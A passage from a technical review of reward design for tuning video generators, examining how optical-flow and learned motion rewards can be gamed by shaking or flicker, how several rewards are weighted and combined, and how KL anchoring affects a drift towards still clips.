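The other rewards in the mixture would have to penalize this shaking, but they can't easily detect it. HPSv3 scores single frames, and each frame of a shaking clip can be sharp. VideoAlign usually samples about two frames per second, and a 12-pixel shift between frames half a second apart looks like ordinary movement.

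The eight pairs also always start at frames 1, 8, 16, 23, 30, 37, 45 and 52. A clip that jerks at those moments and stands still in between would get the maximum score while moving in only 8 of its 52 steps. A generator is unlikely to find that pattern, but random starting frames would rule it out without adding computation.

The reward closely copies VBench's dynamic degree, the test that Choi and colleagues used to judge it. Both measure the fastest 5 percent of motion, using the same flow network and threshold.

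Unlike the reward, VBench requires only about a quarter of the frame pairs to pass, and it compares frames an eighth of a second apart rather than a fifteenth. An object moving at 90 pixels per second just reaches VBench's threshold but earns a reward of only 0.53 in training. The reward reaches its maximum at about 169 pixels per second, so it still favors faster motion well above the speed at which a clip counts as dynamic under VBench.

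The spacing also affects which kinds of shaking VBench can detect. VBench samples roughly every second frame of a video at 15 frames per second, so a picture that jumps left and right on alternate frames is in the same place in every sampled frame, and VBench would classify the clip as still. A clip whose picture takes two frames to swing each way passes both tests. Frame-by-frame shaking therefore can't explain the success of the 54 moving clips, but slower shaking would fit the scores.

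### Subtracting the movement of the whole picture

For SkyReels-I2V, the image-to-video generator, Choi and colleagues used another version. They subtract the median flow of each pair from mₖ and average the result over the eight pairs. With m as that average, the reward is

R = clip((m − 3)/2, 0, 1) × clip((8 − m)/3, 0, 1)

where clip(z, 0, 1) replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. This creates a window with a peak at 5 pixels:

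| Average flow above the median, in pixels | Reward |
|---|---|
| 3 or less | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1 |
| 6.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 or more | 0 |

In a uniform pan or a sideways shake, every pixel moves equally far. The fastest pixels then match the median, so m is zero and the clip gets no reward.

Rotating the whole picture still produces a high reward. If each frame rotates by 2 degrees relative to the last, in alternating directions, pixels near the corners of a 400 × 640 frame move about 12 pixels and the median pixel moves about 7. The difference is 4.9 pixels, which gives a reward of roughly 0.97. The fake-motion clips in the editing study used rotations of up to 2 degrees.

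A single jolt can also earn a high reward, because the formula averages the flow before applying the window. If part of an otherwise still picture jumps 40 pixels in one of the eight pairs, the average is 5 and the clip earns the full reward. Under the simpler capped reward, the same jolt would earn an eighth of the maximum. Applying the window to each pair separately would again limit the reward from a single jolt.

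Much genuine action also falls outside the reward window. An athlete who crosses the full frame during a 3.5-second clip moves about 12 pixels per frame, which earns zero. If the camera follows her, the moving background sets the median, and only the difference in motion between her limbs and the background can earn a reward.

The speed at the peak of the window is also almost the same as VBench's threshold for counting a clip as dynamic. At this resolution, that threshold is about 9.4 pixels per eighth of a second, or 5 pixels per frame at 15 frames per second. The match isn't exact because VBench doesn't subtract the median.

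### Speed, smoothness and rigidity multiplied together

Ban and colleagues measure motion in three dimensions. Their reconstruction estimates where the camera was in each frame and how every visible point moved through the scene, so camera movement should mostly drop out. The reward in Stream4D multiplies three factors:

R = g(m) × smoothness × rigidity

g(m) = exp(−(m − 0.020)² / (2 × 0.010²))

smoothness = exp(−(average change in velocity) / m)

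rigidity = exp(−200 × (average velocity difference between neighbouring points))

Here m is the average speed of the fastest 20 percent of points, in the reconstruction's own units. The target of 0.020 is the median speed in clips from the untuned generator. The rigidity formula adds the horizontal and vertical differences, and the smoothness formula has a tiny constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero.

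In a frozen clip, smoothness and rigidity are both 1, but g(0) is 0.14, so the clip earns 0.14. If the subject jumps back and forth at exactly the target speed, g is 1, but its velocity flips from v to −v at every step. This change is twice the speed, so smoothness is exp(−2), also 0.14, and the clip earns no more than a frozen one.

Gentler rocking scores higher. If the subject reverses direction only at every fourth step, the average change in velocity is half the speed, and smoothness rises to 0.61. The reconstruction also uses just 26 frames from clips of 81 or 165 frames, so it can miss jitter between those frames.

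Ban and colleagues tested whether this elaborate shape was necessary by training each of their three generators with simpler versions. In each cell below, the first number is the Gemini judge's motion-preservation score, and the second is the percentage of its consistency comparisons in which the tuned generator beat the original.

| Motion reward | Self Forcing | Causal Forcing | LongLive |
|---|---|---|---|
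| Full product | 0.833 / 82.2 | 0.765 / 73.9 | 0.706 / 74.2 |
| Linear: m × smoothness × rigidity | 0.923 / 71.2 | 0.578 / 61.8 | 0.884 / 58.6 |
| g(m) alone | 0.795 / 75.8 | 0.619 / 58.4 | 0.978 / 64.0 |
| Smoothness × rigidity, without g(m) | 0.406 / 36.4 | 0.396 / 31.2 | 0.699 / 74.1 |
| The three factors added | 0.750 / 75.9 | 0.525 / 44.4 | 0.995 / 30.6 |

The linear reward increases with speed, with no cap or target. On Self Forcing and LongLive, it preserved more motion than the full product but won fewer comparisons, so the extra movement came with less consistent objects. On Causal Forcing, it preserved less motion than the full product, which is odd for a reward that favours speed. These are single training runs, and this result suggests that runs can vary a good deal.

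Adding the factors instead of multiplying them weakens the protection against both frozen and violent clips. A frozen clip earns 2.14 out of 3 from the sum, compared with 0.14 out of 1 from the product. A violent clip at the target speed, with smoothness and rigidity of 0.2 each, earns 1.4 from the sum and 0.04 from the product. Causal Forcing lost more motion with the sum. LongLive kept nearly all of its motion, but its picture deteriorated badly. VideoAlign, which was not a training reward here, scored its visual quality above the original's in only 30.6 percent of cases, compared with 81.6 percent for the full product.

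Even the full product is not enough on its own to prevent incoherent motion. When Ban and colleagues dropped the reconstruction reward and kept the motion term and an image reward, Self Forcing scored 0.983 for preserved motion but won only 24.2 percent of comparisons. LongLive won 80.2 percent under the same change.

Raising the target increases motion. On Self Forcing, targets of 0.010, 0.020 and 0.030 gave motion scores of 0.522, 0.833 and 0.916. Setting the target too low will therefore suppress motion, even though the reward was meant to protect it. The share of comparisons won was highest at the middle target, at 82.2 percent, against 44.7 percent at the lowest and 74.4 percent at the highest.

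### Learning what real motion looks like

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT*, replaced hand-written rules about good motion with networks that learn to distinguish real from generated movement. They began with a classic equation for how brightness changes as things move. If a pixel has brightness I and its content moves with velocity (u, v), the residual is

δ = ∂I/∂t + u·∂I/∂h + v·∂I/∂w

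where h and w are the vertical and horizontal positions. The residual is the change in brightness that movement doesn't explain, so it resembles warping error. When Ye and colleagues minimised it directly, they got blurry, static videos. This is an observed case of the bias that algebra predicts for warping error.

Real footage has residuals too, because of shadows, changing light and camera noise. Ye and colleagues therefore train a network, called a discriminator, to tell real residual maps from generated ones. A separate discriminator does the same for longer movements, using the paths of 1,024 points chosen at random in the first frame and tracked through the whole clip. Each discriminator estimates the probability p that the clip is real, and its reward is log(p/(1 − p)), limited to a fixed range.

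If the real videos contain plenty of movement, both networks should classify frozen clips as fake, along with clips that flicker unnaturally. The random choice of points also makes it harder for the generator to earn the reward by adding motion in a few predictable places. Ye and colleagues keep retraining the discriminators on the generator's latest clips during tuning, so the discriminators soon learn to detect tricks that worked at first.

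Their starting problem was a loss of motion without any preference tuning. They fine-tuned SVD, an image-to-video generator, on about 4,000 real clips, and the video model Wan2.2 on footage of things melting, tearing and deforming. Ordinary fine-tuning on this footage made both generators much stiller:

| Version | Motion score | VBench appearance | Fréchet Video Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVD, base model | 4.39 | 83.68 | 395.87 |
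| SVD, ordinary fine-tuning | 2.69 | 85.07 | 322.81 |
| SVD, SHIFT | 4.40 | 83.69 | 396.45 |
| Wan2.2, base model | 2.96 | 86.29 | 284.68 |
| Wan2.2, ordinary fine-tuning | 1.94 | 87.14 | 151.44 |
| Wan2.2, SHIFT | 2.93 | 86.38 | 282.24 |

Fréchet Video Distance compares the statistics of generated and real videos, and lower is better. It improved while motion fell, which fits earlier findings that it is much more sensitive to how single frames look than to movement. On SVD, dynamic degree fell from 67 to 33 percent. Wu and colleagues had seen almost no change in dynamic degree when they trained their text-to-video model on 55,000 real videos, so fine-tuning on real footage doesn't always reduce motion. However, they used a different kind of generator and had selected the videos for challenging movement.

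SHIFT prevented the loss but also eliminated nearly all the gains from ordinary fine-tuning. Its scores are almost identical to the base model's in every column. SHIFT includes the ordinary fine-tuning loss as an anchor, so either the motion rewards cancelled its effect almost perfectly or training barely changed the generator. The unchanged Fréchet Video Distance makes the second explanation more likely. On Wan2.2, SHIFT and the base model also received almost the same share of favourable answers to VisionReward's questions about motion (45.30 and 45.39 percent), compared with 37.12 percent after ordinary fine-tuning.

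The ablations are more informative about gaming, because some versions changed the generator a lot. All of these results are for SVD:

| Version | VBench motion | VBench appearance | Fréchet Video Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 85.89 | 83.68 | 395.87 |
| Residual discriminator only, ResNet-34 | 94.72 | 77.27 | 636.2 |
| Residual discriminator only, ViT-Base | 91.01 | 81.62 | 502.6 |
| Full method | 86.98 | 83.63 | 401.76 |

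The VBench motion score here averages flickering, smoothness and dynamic degree. The version with the best motion score had by far the worst image quality. Ye and colleagues attribute its score to superficial texture artifacts that the ResNet misidentified as real dynamics. ResNet-34 works mainly on small neighbourhoods of pixels, while the larger ViT-Base can compare distant parts of the frame, which may make it less prone to errors caused by local texture.

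Point tracks helped separate movement from texture. Adding the point-track discriminator to a version with the residual reward raised dynamic degree from 68.54 to 75.93 and barely changed appearance. But the gain didn't last when the discriminators stayed fixed. The overall VBench score fell from 84.76 to 81.90 between the seventh and ninth rounds of training, even though the reward rose throughout training, from −5.15 to −2.22. With retrained discriminators, the VBench score stayed between 84.6 and 84.8.

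### A learned score in a distillation run

*Reward Forcing* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) took a simpler approach and used VideoAlign's motion-quality score as the motion reward. (The similarly named *Reward-Forcing*, which scored only the last frame, is a different project.) Motion increased, even though elsewhere the same score had favoured stuttering copies of edited videos and had been part of both reward mixtures that left Wan2.1 almost motionless.

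Lu and colleagues were distilling Wan2.1 into a fast generator that streams video in chunks. In this kind of distillation, a gradient pulls the student's clips towards those of the slow original, the teacher. Lu and colleagues noticed that students became stiller as training went on. A clip with little motion can look good and resemble the teacher's output closely enough that the ordinary gradient hardly corrects it. Their remedy multiplies the gradient for each clip by a weight:

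weight = exp(r / β)

where r is the motion-quality score. The student then learns most from the clips with the best scores. At their chosen β of 1/2, one extra point of motion quality makes a clip count 7.4 times as much, and at 1/5 it counts 148 times as much.

| β | Effect of one extra point on the weight | Dynamic degree | Background consistency | Motion smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward | none | 43.75 | 95.85 | 98.91 |
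| 1 | × 2.7 | 54.68 | 95.14 | 98.31 |
| 2/3 | × 4.5 | 60.93 | 95.02 | 98.46 |
| 1/2 | × 7.4 | 64.06 | 95.07 | 98.82 |
| 1/3 | × 20 | 58.59 | 94.94 | 98.43 |
| 1/5 | × 148 | 94.53 | 92.40 | 96.40 |

The percentages match whole numbers of clips out of 128, so at β = 1/2 the number of moving clips rose from 56 to 82, which is unlikely to be chance. The gain at β = 1/5 is much less reassuring because background consistency and smoothness both fell sharply, and image quality dropped from 71.42 without the reward to 68.26. With such extreme weights, a few clips can dominate an update, and part of the extra flow probably came from unstable pictures.

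It is unclear why the same score helped here but did so much damage in the velocity-matching run. One difference is that Lu and colleagues used a teacher that generates good motion. The reward changes how much each clip counts, but the gradient still points towards the teacher's output, whereas Choi and colleagues trained without an anchor. Lu and colleagues also updated the generator on fewer than 8,000 clips, about a third as many as in the default velocity-matching run.

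Twenty people rated one-minute videos from four streaming generators on a scale from 1 to 4. For the naturalness and richness of movement, Reward Forcing scored 3.72, LongLive 2.38 and Self Forcing 1.75. The study compares complete systems, and Reward Forcing also had a new kind of memory, so its higher score can't be attributed to the reward alone.

The ratings also show a weakness in the flow measure. On one-minute videos, Self Forcing had a higher dynamic degree than LongLive (54.94 against 35.54), yet people rated its movement lower. Its picture deteriorates badly over a minute, which can add optical flow and make real movement look unnatural.

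### Flicker and camera shake

*Rethinking Reward Signals in Video GRPO* (Li, Liang et al., 2025) gives the most direct description of a generator gaming a motion reward. The paper introduces TaRoS, a method for adjusting the weights of several rewards during training. It warns that when motion rewards come too early or count too heavily, the generator may produce rapid flicker or unstable camera shake, which raise the motion score but lower visual quality and consistency. An illustrated example shows a generator sacrificing visual quality for motion.

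The example illustrates the risk, but Li, Liang and colleagues don't report how often the shake occurs, how large it is or how much it adds to the motion score. Their rewards came from VideoAlign and a general vision-language model, so the example shows that learned scores can reward spurious movement but is weaker evidence that optical-flow formulas do.

The evidence that those formulas lead to shaking is still mostly arithmetic. The main results from Choi and colleagues give no sign that their generators learned to shake, twist or jolt the picture. But the team judged the tuned videos by VBench and reward scores, which would not readily reveal such motion. Two simple checks would help. One is to track points through the tuned clips and divide the total distance each point travels by the distance between its start and end positions. A runner crossing the frame has a ratio near 1, and a shaking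 picture has a very large one. Waving and dancing also produce large ratios, so the tuned clips have to be compared with the base model's clips for the same prompts. The other check is to show people both versions and ask specifically about shaking.

Training runs have produced other shortcuts. Texture artifacts fooled SHIFT's residual discriminator, and LongLive generated incoherent clips when Ban and colleagues added their three factors. In both cases, the motion scores looked excellent but the picture got worse. Neither study reports camera shake as the cause.

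Learned video rewards may be a weak defence against these tricks. Lu and colleagues list frame jitter among the subtle faults that current video reward models struggle to capture. If a developer adds a flow reward and relies on a video reward to keep the movement smooth, the video reward may hardly detect jitter.

### Prompts that call for stillness

None of these motion rewards takes the prompt as an input, so a video of a candle in a dark room has the same target as a video of a motorcycle race, and that target is wrong for the candle.

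Suppose one clip shows the candle from a fixed camera and another lets the camera drift by 3 pixels per frame. If the flame is too small to matter, the capped flow reward is about 0 for the first clip and 0.27 for the second. Choi and colleagues give this reward a weight of 0.7, so the drift adds 0.19 to the total. Text alignment has a weight of 1.5, so the drifting clip still gets the higher total unless its text-alignment score is at least 0.13 lower. There is little reason to expect that if the prompt doesn't mention the camera. The windowed version rewards neither the drift nor the steady clip.

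Stream4D's target has the same problem with both slow and fast scenes. A video of a sleeping cat breathing at a speed of 0.002 gets 0.20 from g(m), while one of the cat fidgeting at 0.008 gets 0.49. A race at 0.050 gets only 0.01, so training would make the sleeping cat move more and the race move more slowly.

The size of this effect on training depends on how the method scales the rewards. Ordinary GRPO divides by the spread within each prompt's group, so even a tiny difference between two candle clips becomes a full-strength signal. Choi and colleagues divide by the spread across the whole batch, so a group of clips that are all nearly still, and otherwise alike, produces only a weak signal.

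Ban and colleagues tested 500 randomly chosen prompts, most of which called for little movement, and the results are somewhat reassuring. Stream4D won between 64.9 and 75.1 percent of the Gemini judge's comparisons with the three original generators. VideoAlign also scored the tuned clips higher than the originals on text alignment in 52.8 to 65.4 percent of cases, so they don't seem to have drifted from their prompts. However, the highest rating on the judge's motion scale is "preserved", so the scale can register lost motion, such as a sprinter slowing down, but not added motion, such as waves on a calm lake.

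No single target suits every prompt, but the target can vary by prompt. The easiest change is to grade prompts by how much movement they call for, as DEVIL and V.I.P. do for evaluation, and to switch off the motion reward for prompts that call for stillness. The developer could also generate several clips per prompt with the base model and use their median speed as the target. That would suit both the cat and the race, but it would also preserve the base model's tendency towards stillness. For prompts that call for action, the target would have to come from another source, such as real videos with similar captions.

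VBench already has prompts for still scenes, on which VideoCrafter had a dynamic degree of 0. A basic test would be to measure dynamic degree on these prompts before and after tuning with a motion reward, which would show how many of the scenes had started to move.

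## Combining several rewards

A video generator trained only for picture quality may show a sprinter standing still, and one trained with a motion reward that ignores the prompt may show a sleeping cat fidgeting. Many developers train on several rewards at once so that each limits the damage from the others. Whether this works depends on how they combine the scores and on whether any reward scores a moving clip higher than a still one.

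### LongCat-Video's four rewards

Meituan used this approach for LongCat-Video, which it released in October 2025. When it trained with HPSv3 alone, the outputs drifted towards stillness. Adding a motion-quality reward countered the drift, and HPSv3 still improved the pictures. The final mixture has four rewards, each with a weight of 1:

- **General HPSv3** averages HPSv3 over all frames. It replaces the caption with "A high-quality image", so it measures only how good the frames look.
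- **Percentile HPSv3** uses the real caption, but averages only the best-scoring 30 percent of frames.
- **Motion quality** comes from a version of VideoAlign that Meituan fine-tuned on its own annotations. It receives the video in greyscale.
- **Text alignment** comes from another fine-tuned version of VideoAlign, which receives the video in colour.

The 30 percent rule, which averages only the top-scoring 30 percent of frames, is for clips whose content changes. If a man opens a door and leaves, the frames of the empty room match the caption badly and would lower a plain average. The rule also weakens the incentive to freeze. Suppose seven frames out of ten score 0.6 and three score 0.9. The plain average is 0.69, and freezing the clip on a good frame raises it to 0.90. The average of the top three frames is 0.90 whether or not the clip freezes.

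However, most of the clip no longer affects this score. Meituan trained on clips of 93 frames, or about six seconds, so under two seconds of good frames are enough for a high score. The general HPSv3 reward covers the other four seconds, but it is a plain average and brings back the incentive to freeze motion.

Meituan's motion scorer had favoured certain colours, and converting its input to greyscale made it rely more on movement. The scorer's error on held-out data also started to rise later in training than it had with colour, a sign of less overfitting. But greyscale doesn't correct a bias towards stillness, because removing colour doesn't change how much a clip moves. It could also hide a fault, since a shirt that flickers between red and green of equal brightness looks steady without colour.

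Meituan's evidence that the motion reward prevented stillness is a figure with example frames. Meituan doesn't report how many clips went still under HPSv3 alone, or how much movement returned with the full mixture of rewards. Human raters preferred LongCat-Video's motion to Wan2.2's under guidelines that marked down prolonged stillness, so the finished generator is probably not static in general. But the raters didn't compare it with its base model, and some of the result may come from pretraining, since Meituan measured optical flow in the footage to filter out clips with little movement. When animating a starting image, LongCat-Video scored 3.59 out of 5 for motion quality, the lowest of four systems.

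### Equal weights can have unequal effects

Adding raw scores would let the reward with the widest scale dominate. If the clips for one prompt differ by 2 points in HPSv3 and by 0.2 in motion quality, HPSv3 counts ten times as much at equal weights. Meituan therefore turns each reward into an advantage before adding them. For clip i and reward k,

Aₖ,ᵢ = (rₖ,ᵢ − mean of the group) / (largest standard deviation of reward k in any group)

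total advantage of clip i = Σₖ wₖ · Aₖ,ᵢ

GRPO's update is proportional to the advantage, so the combined update equals the weighted sum of the updates that each reward would produce separately, apart from the cap on the update's size.

Ordinary GRPO divides score differences by each group's own standard deviation, so even tiny differences can produce large advantages. Meituan instead divides by the largest standard deviation among the 64 prompts in the batch. If one group's scores are 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03 and another's are 1, 2, 3 and 4, the first group's advantages become 100 times smaller than under the ordinary rule. Meituan made this change because small score differences are often errors of the reward model. The change should also help preserve motion, since a slightly higher score for the stillest of four similar clips now has little effect.

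However, the change can upset the balance between rewards. Suppose that one prompt's spread in visual quality scores is half the largest in the batch, while its spread in motion quality scores is a tenth of the largest for that reward. Typical advantages are then about 0.5 for visual quality and 0.1 for motion quality, so visual quality has five times the influence even though both weights are 1. A single prompt with very different motion scores can cause this imbalance by raising the denominator for all the other prompts.

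Meituan also changed how much the model learns from the rewards at each denoising step. It shows that the ordinary update contains the factor √(Δt·(1 − t)/t), where Δt is the step size. For steps of equal size, the factor at t = 0.95 is less than a quarter of its value at t = 0.5, so the model learns least from the noisy steps, which settle the broad motion. Meituan cancels this factor and adds randomness at only one of the 16 steps, always among the first six. This gives a motion reward more control over the broad motion, but it also gives HPSv3 more control over it.

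### What a larger weight can and cannot fix

For example, a model might generate a still clip and a moving clip for the same prompt. The still clip has fewer visible flaws, so its visual advantage is +1, but its motion advantage is −0.5. The moving clip has a visual advantage of −1 and a motion advantage of +0.5.

| Clip | Visual | Motion | Total with equal weights | Total with motion weighted 3 to 1 |
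|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still | +1 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Moving | −1 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

If a still clip scores 1 for visual quality and −0.5 for motion, and the two rewards have weights v and m, its total is v − 0.5m. Training reinforces the still clip unless motion has more than twice the weight of visual quality.

In LongCat-Video's mixture, the threshold could be higher because two of the four rewards come from HPSv3. If both gave the still clip an advantage of +1, the motion reward would need more than four times the weight of either one to outweigh them, unless text alignment also favoured the moving clip. Setting all four weights to 1 therefore doesn't treat picture quality and motion equally.

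Now suppose that the motion scorer also favours the still clip, giving it +0.5. The total becomes v + 0.5m, which is positive for any positive weights, and raising m favours the still clip even more. For example, VideoAlign's motion-quality score favoured stilled copies of edited videos, and a mixture of that score with text alignment and HPSv3 left Wan2.1 with only 4 moving clips out of 72.

LongCat-Video combines almost the same rewards, with a better outcome. Meituan's fine-tuning may have corrected the motion score, though other differences between the two projects could also matter. Using Meituan's scorer to score moving clips and naturally calm clips from the same prompts would show whether the correction explains the better outcome.

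*KVPO* (Zhang, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tuned two chunk-by-chunk generators, LongLive and MemFlow, with a similar mixture that used the official VideoAlign. It combined average HPSv3 with VideoAlign's motion-quality and text-alignment scores to limit reward hacking. All three scores rose on both generators. On short LongLive videos, HPSv3 rose from 8.86 to 10.21 and motion quality from 1.80 to 1.89.

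This doesn't show that the mixture protected motion, because the motion score was part of the reward. Zhang and colleagues did not report the amount of movement. On the short LongLive videos, VBench's quality score fell from 81.89 to 81.44, while a separate consistency score rose from 89.12 to 89.56. Under the leaderboard's weights, a drop of about six points in dynamic degree could explain the lower quality score, but so could small losses elsewhere. In a study with 32 people, the tuned generators received most of the votes for motion quality on long videos, so viewers at least didn't find the motion worse.

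### Weights that change during training

Fixed reward weights can become unsuitable as the generator improves. Once nearly all its clips are sharp, a sharpness score no longer separates good candidates from bad ones, and the remaining differences in score may be mostly noise. The TaRoS method shifts weight away from such scores.

It first appeared in November 2025 under the name Self-Paced GRPO. Li, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Growing with the Generator*, used a general vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, as the scorer and gave it increasingly demanding instructions. The first stage covers visual quality, the second adds consistency over time, and the third adds text alignment. The weights change gradually:

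wⱼ = exp(α·gⱼ) / Σₗ exp(α·gₗ)

gⱼ = h(average of reward j − τⱼ) + β·(Sⱼ₋₁ − Sⱼ)

Here h is a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1, τⱼ is a threshold, and α and β set how sharply the weights respond. S is the Hoyer index of the scores in a group of G clips:

S = (√G − (sum of scores)/√(sum of squared scores)) / (√G − 1)

If all 16 clips in a group score 0.75, S is 0, its lowest value. If one clip scores 1 and the rest score 0, S is 1. Li and colleagues interpret S the other way around. They take a high S to mean that most clips get similar scores, so that weight should move on to the next reward. As a result, when one reward stops separating the clips, their formula lowers the weight of the next reward instead of raising it. The effect is probably small, because S is only 0.003 when half the clips score 0.70 and half score 0.80.

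The other term has a similar problem. It gives a reward more weight when the generator already does well on it, whereas the paper describes a high average as the signal to move on. Either the printed formula is wrong or the weights changed differently than the text describes.

These are the results on the small Wan2.1 model:

| Version | Scorer | Dynamic degree | VBench total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | none | 56.94 | 79.58 |
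| DanceGRPO | VideoAlign | 58.33 | 79.46 |
| Self-Paced GRPO | Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 55.56 | 79.67 |
| Self-Paced GRPO | Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion parameters | 58.33 | 80.22 |

The total is 0.76 points above DanceGRPO's with the larger scorer and 0.21 above with the smaller one. The comparison changes both the scorer and the weighting, so the gain can't be attributed to the changing weights alone. The motion results are even less informative. If each prompt had one clip, the four dynamic degrees would correspond to 41, 42, 40 and 42 moving clips out of 72.

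On the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1, dynamic degree rose from 52.78 to 56.94, a difference of three clips, and the total score rose from 81.46 to 82.09. For HunyuanVideo, the paper reports higher scores for smoothness, flickering and consistency, but it does not report dynamic degree. All of these higher scores can also result from reduced movement.

A separate experiment isolates the effect of the schedule better because it uses the Qwen scorer throughout. Training on all three rewards from the start raised VideoAlign's text-alignment score from −1.91 to −1.08, while introducing them in stages raised it to −0.71. Motion quality barely differed (0.301 and 0.309). Training on visual quality alone gave the highest motion-quality score, 0.310, although that run did not reward motion. Introducing the rewards in stages may therefore help a generator follow its prompts, but there is no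 evidence yet that it preserves movement.

Li and colleagues chose Qwen partly because VideoAlign's average scores varied far more than Qwen's between categories of real stock footage. They measured this variation by dividing the standard deviation by the mean, which is unreliable here because the zero point of VideoAlign's scores is arbitrary. Also, GRPO compares clips made for the same prompt, so a constant bonus for a category such as landscapes would cancel out.

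Even a corrected version of the formula could fail on motion. Motion scores vary little across clips when every clip moves well, but also when every clip is equally still. In the second case, a rule based only on spread would reduce the weight on motion just when motion most needs improving. The average score can distinguish the two cases, but only if the scorer gives still clips low scores. The order of the stages is another risk because text alignment, the reward most likely to penalize a missing sprint, comes last. By then, the generator may rarely produce a sprint to reinforce.

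### Merging scores or discarding the pair

DPO needs only a winner and a loser, so developers who label pairs automatically can handle conflicting scores when they choose the pairs. *VideoDPO*, by Liu and colleagues, merges its automatic scores into one number, called OmniScore.

Combining several rewards into one score lets a high score on one quality make up for a low score on another. Suppose a calm clip scores 0.9 for picture quality and 0.3 for motion, and a lively one scores 0.6 and 0.5. With equal weights, the calm clip wins by 1.2 to 1.1. DPO uses only the order of the two clips, so training favors the calm clip's stillness along with its picture quality. VideoDPO's OmniScore also includes smoothness and coherence between frames, which can add to the problem because still clips do well on both. In practice, VideoDPO training lowered dynamic degree on one generator and raised it on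 two.

Xu and colleagues instead keep a pair only if the winner scores at least as high as the loser on every dimension that VisionReward measures. The calm clip above wins on picture quality but loses on motion, so they discard the pair, and it doesn't push the generator toward either stillness or movement.

Such conflicts are common. When Xu and colleagues chose about 5,300 pairs by total score alone, in 28 percent of them the winner scored worse than the loser on at least one dimension. Training on those pairs lowered the generator's text-alignment score from 1.733 to 1.697, while training on pairs chosen by the stricter rule raised it to 1.766. With the stricter rule, the dynamics score also fell by 21 percent instead of 36 percent.

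That remaining fall is surprising, because no winner in the strict set had a lower dynamics score than its loser. Ties are one likely reason. The dynamics score counts only camera movement, so the rule does not protect the subject's motion. If the camera is fixed in both clips, a skateboarder who stands still ties with one who jumps, and the still clip can win the pair because its limbs are cleaner.

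Applying the rule to finer categories didn't improve the result further. The overall VisionReward score rose from 4.303 to 4.573 when winners had to match or beat losers on every dimension, but only to 4.539 when they had to do so on every sub-dimension and 4.514 on every question. To keep about 5,000 pairs under the finer rules, Xu and colleagues accepted smaller gaps in total score, which may have made the labels less reliable. Adding a direct measure of object motion to the original rule would be a more targeted fix, though videos could then win pairs because they shake or flicker.

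Discarding pairs also loses information. A lively clip with one slightly blurred hand may be much better than a frozen clip with perfect hands, but the strict rule discards that pair. Fewer pairs survive as a developer adds more qualities. In the main experiment by Xu and colleagues, the rule left fewer than one usable pair for every two prompts.

### Comparing the three approaches

Fixed weights are the easiest to inspect because a developer can work out in advance, at least for a given spread of scores, how much of an increase in visual quality would outweigh a loss of motion. They also let training favour a lively clip with small flaws, which the strict selection rule never does. But a wrong weight pushes the generator in the same direction in every batch.

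Adaptive weights could correct this during training, but they add thresholds and make the trade-off between rewards harder to trace. They are a poor choice for motion unless the developer also tracks how much the clips move. A simple safeguard would be to keep the motion weight above a minimum, even when motion scores become very similar.

Strict selection is the most cautious of the three and has the most direct evidence that it reduces motion loss, though only on VisionReward's narrow measure. The two runs also used different cutoffs for the gap in total score, so the rule may not explain the whole difference. With MaPO, another pair-based method, the dynamics score started at 0.053 and ended at 0.055 with the rule and 0.052 without it. But MaPO hardly changed the overall score, so there was little optimization for the rule to limit.

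The choice among these approaches probably matters less than the choice of scores, because none of the approaches can favour a moving clip if every score is higher for the still one. Adding a reward for optical flow restored the measured motion that Wan2.1 had lost with a fixed-weight mixture.

### Who sets the trade-off

Reward weights that work for one generator may fail on another. If a generator's fast clips are full of broken limbs, still clips score much higher on visual quality, so the motion reward needs a large weight. On a cleaner generator, the same weight could reward needless movement. Even for one generator, the right weight can change as training removes the flaws.

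Combining rewards can require separate tuning for each generator. Li and colleagues set the thresholds in Self-Paced GRPO by running each stage separately for 50 steps and looking at how much the reward improved. They chose 0.75 for both thresholds on the small Wan2.1 model, 0.75 and 0.73 on the large one, and 0.70 and 0.68 on HunyuanVideo. Zhang and colleagues used the same mix of rewards on LongLive and MemFlow and improved the reward scores on both. This is weak evidence that the mix transfers between generators, because the two systems are similar and the result doesn't show what happened to the amount of motion.

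In most projects, the developer decides how much motion to give up for a cleaner picture. Meituan makes this decision even by setting its weights to 1, because that gives HPSv3 half of the total weight. VisionReward leaves the decision to raters by fitting its weights to their preferences in 1,795 pairs of videos. The videos came from CogVideoX, VideoCrafter2 and Open-Sora, so the weights partly reflect how often lively clips from those generators contained errors. Raters might accept much more movement from a generator that makes fewer mistakes.

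Users can't choose the trade-off in either case, although someone making a dance video would want a different one from someone making a website background. A developer could tune the same base model with several motion weights and show people the resulting videos next to the prompts. If viewers preferred videos made with a high motion weight for dancers and a low one for lakes, the developer could make the weight depend on the prompt.

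## Keeping the model near real video and updating the reward

Changing the reward weights doesn't help if every score in the mixture is higher for still clips. Developers can also use an anchor to limit how much tuning changes the generator, or retrain the reward model during tuning so that its scores stay accurate as the clips change.

### What a KL penalty does to still clips

The usual way to keep the tuned model close to the base model is a KL penalty with weight β. The KL is the average, over clips from the tuned model, of the log of each clip's probability under the tuned model divided by its probability under the base model. Under the ideal tuned model, a clip's probability is proportional to its base probability times exp(r/β), where r is the clip's reward. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this formula to statistical physics and to control theory from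 the mid-2000s.

Suppose 40 percent of the base model's clips are nearly static and score one unit higher than the rest. Their share after ideal tuning is

share = 0.4·exp(1/β) / (0.4·exp(1/β) + 0.6)

This gives a share of 97 percent at β = 0.25, 64 percent at β = 1 and 42 percent at β = 10, but the penalty at β = 10 also blocks most of the improvements that tuning was meant to bring. No value of β brings the share below 40 percent. The anchor limits the shift towards stillness, but it can't correct a reward that favours stillness.

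A reward that scored still and moving clips equally would not reduce the share of still clips either. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that two outputs with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities however small β is. The still clips would therefore stay at 40 percent. To bring them down to 10 percent, the reward would have to score moving clips 1.79β higher.

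The KL penalty is also small when the base model already makes many still clips. If 40% of the base model's clips are still, a tuned model that makes only still clips has a KL of ln(1/0.4), or 0.92. At β = 0.25, the penalty is 0.23, while the average reward rises by 0.6.

### Anchoring to real videos

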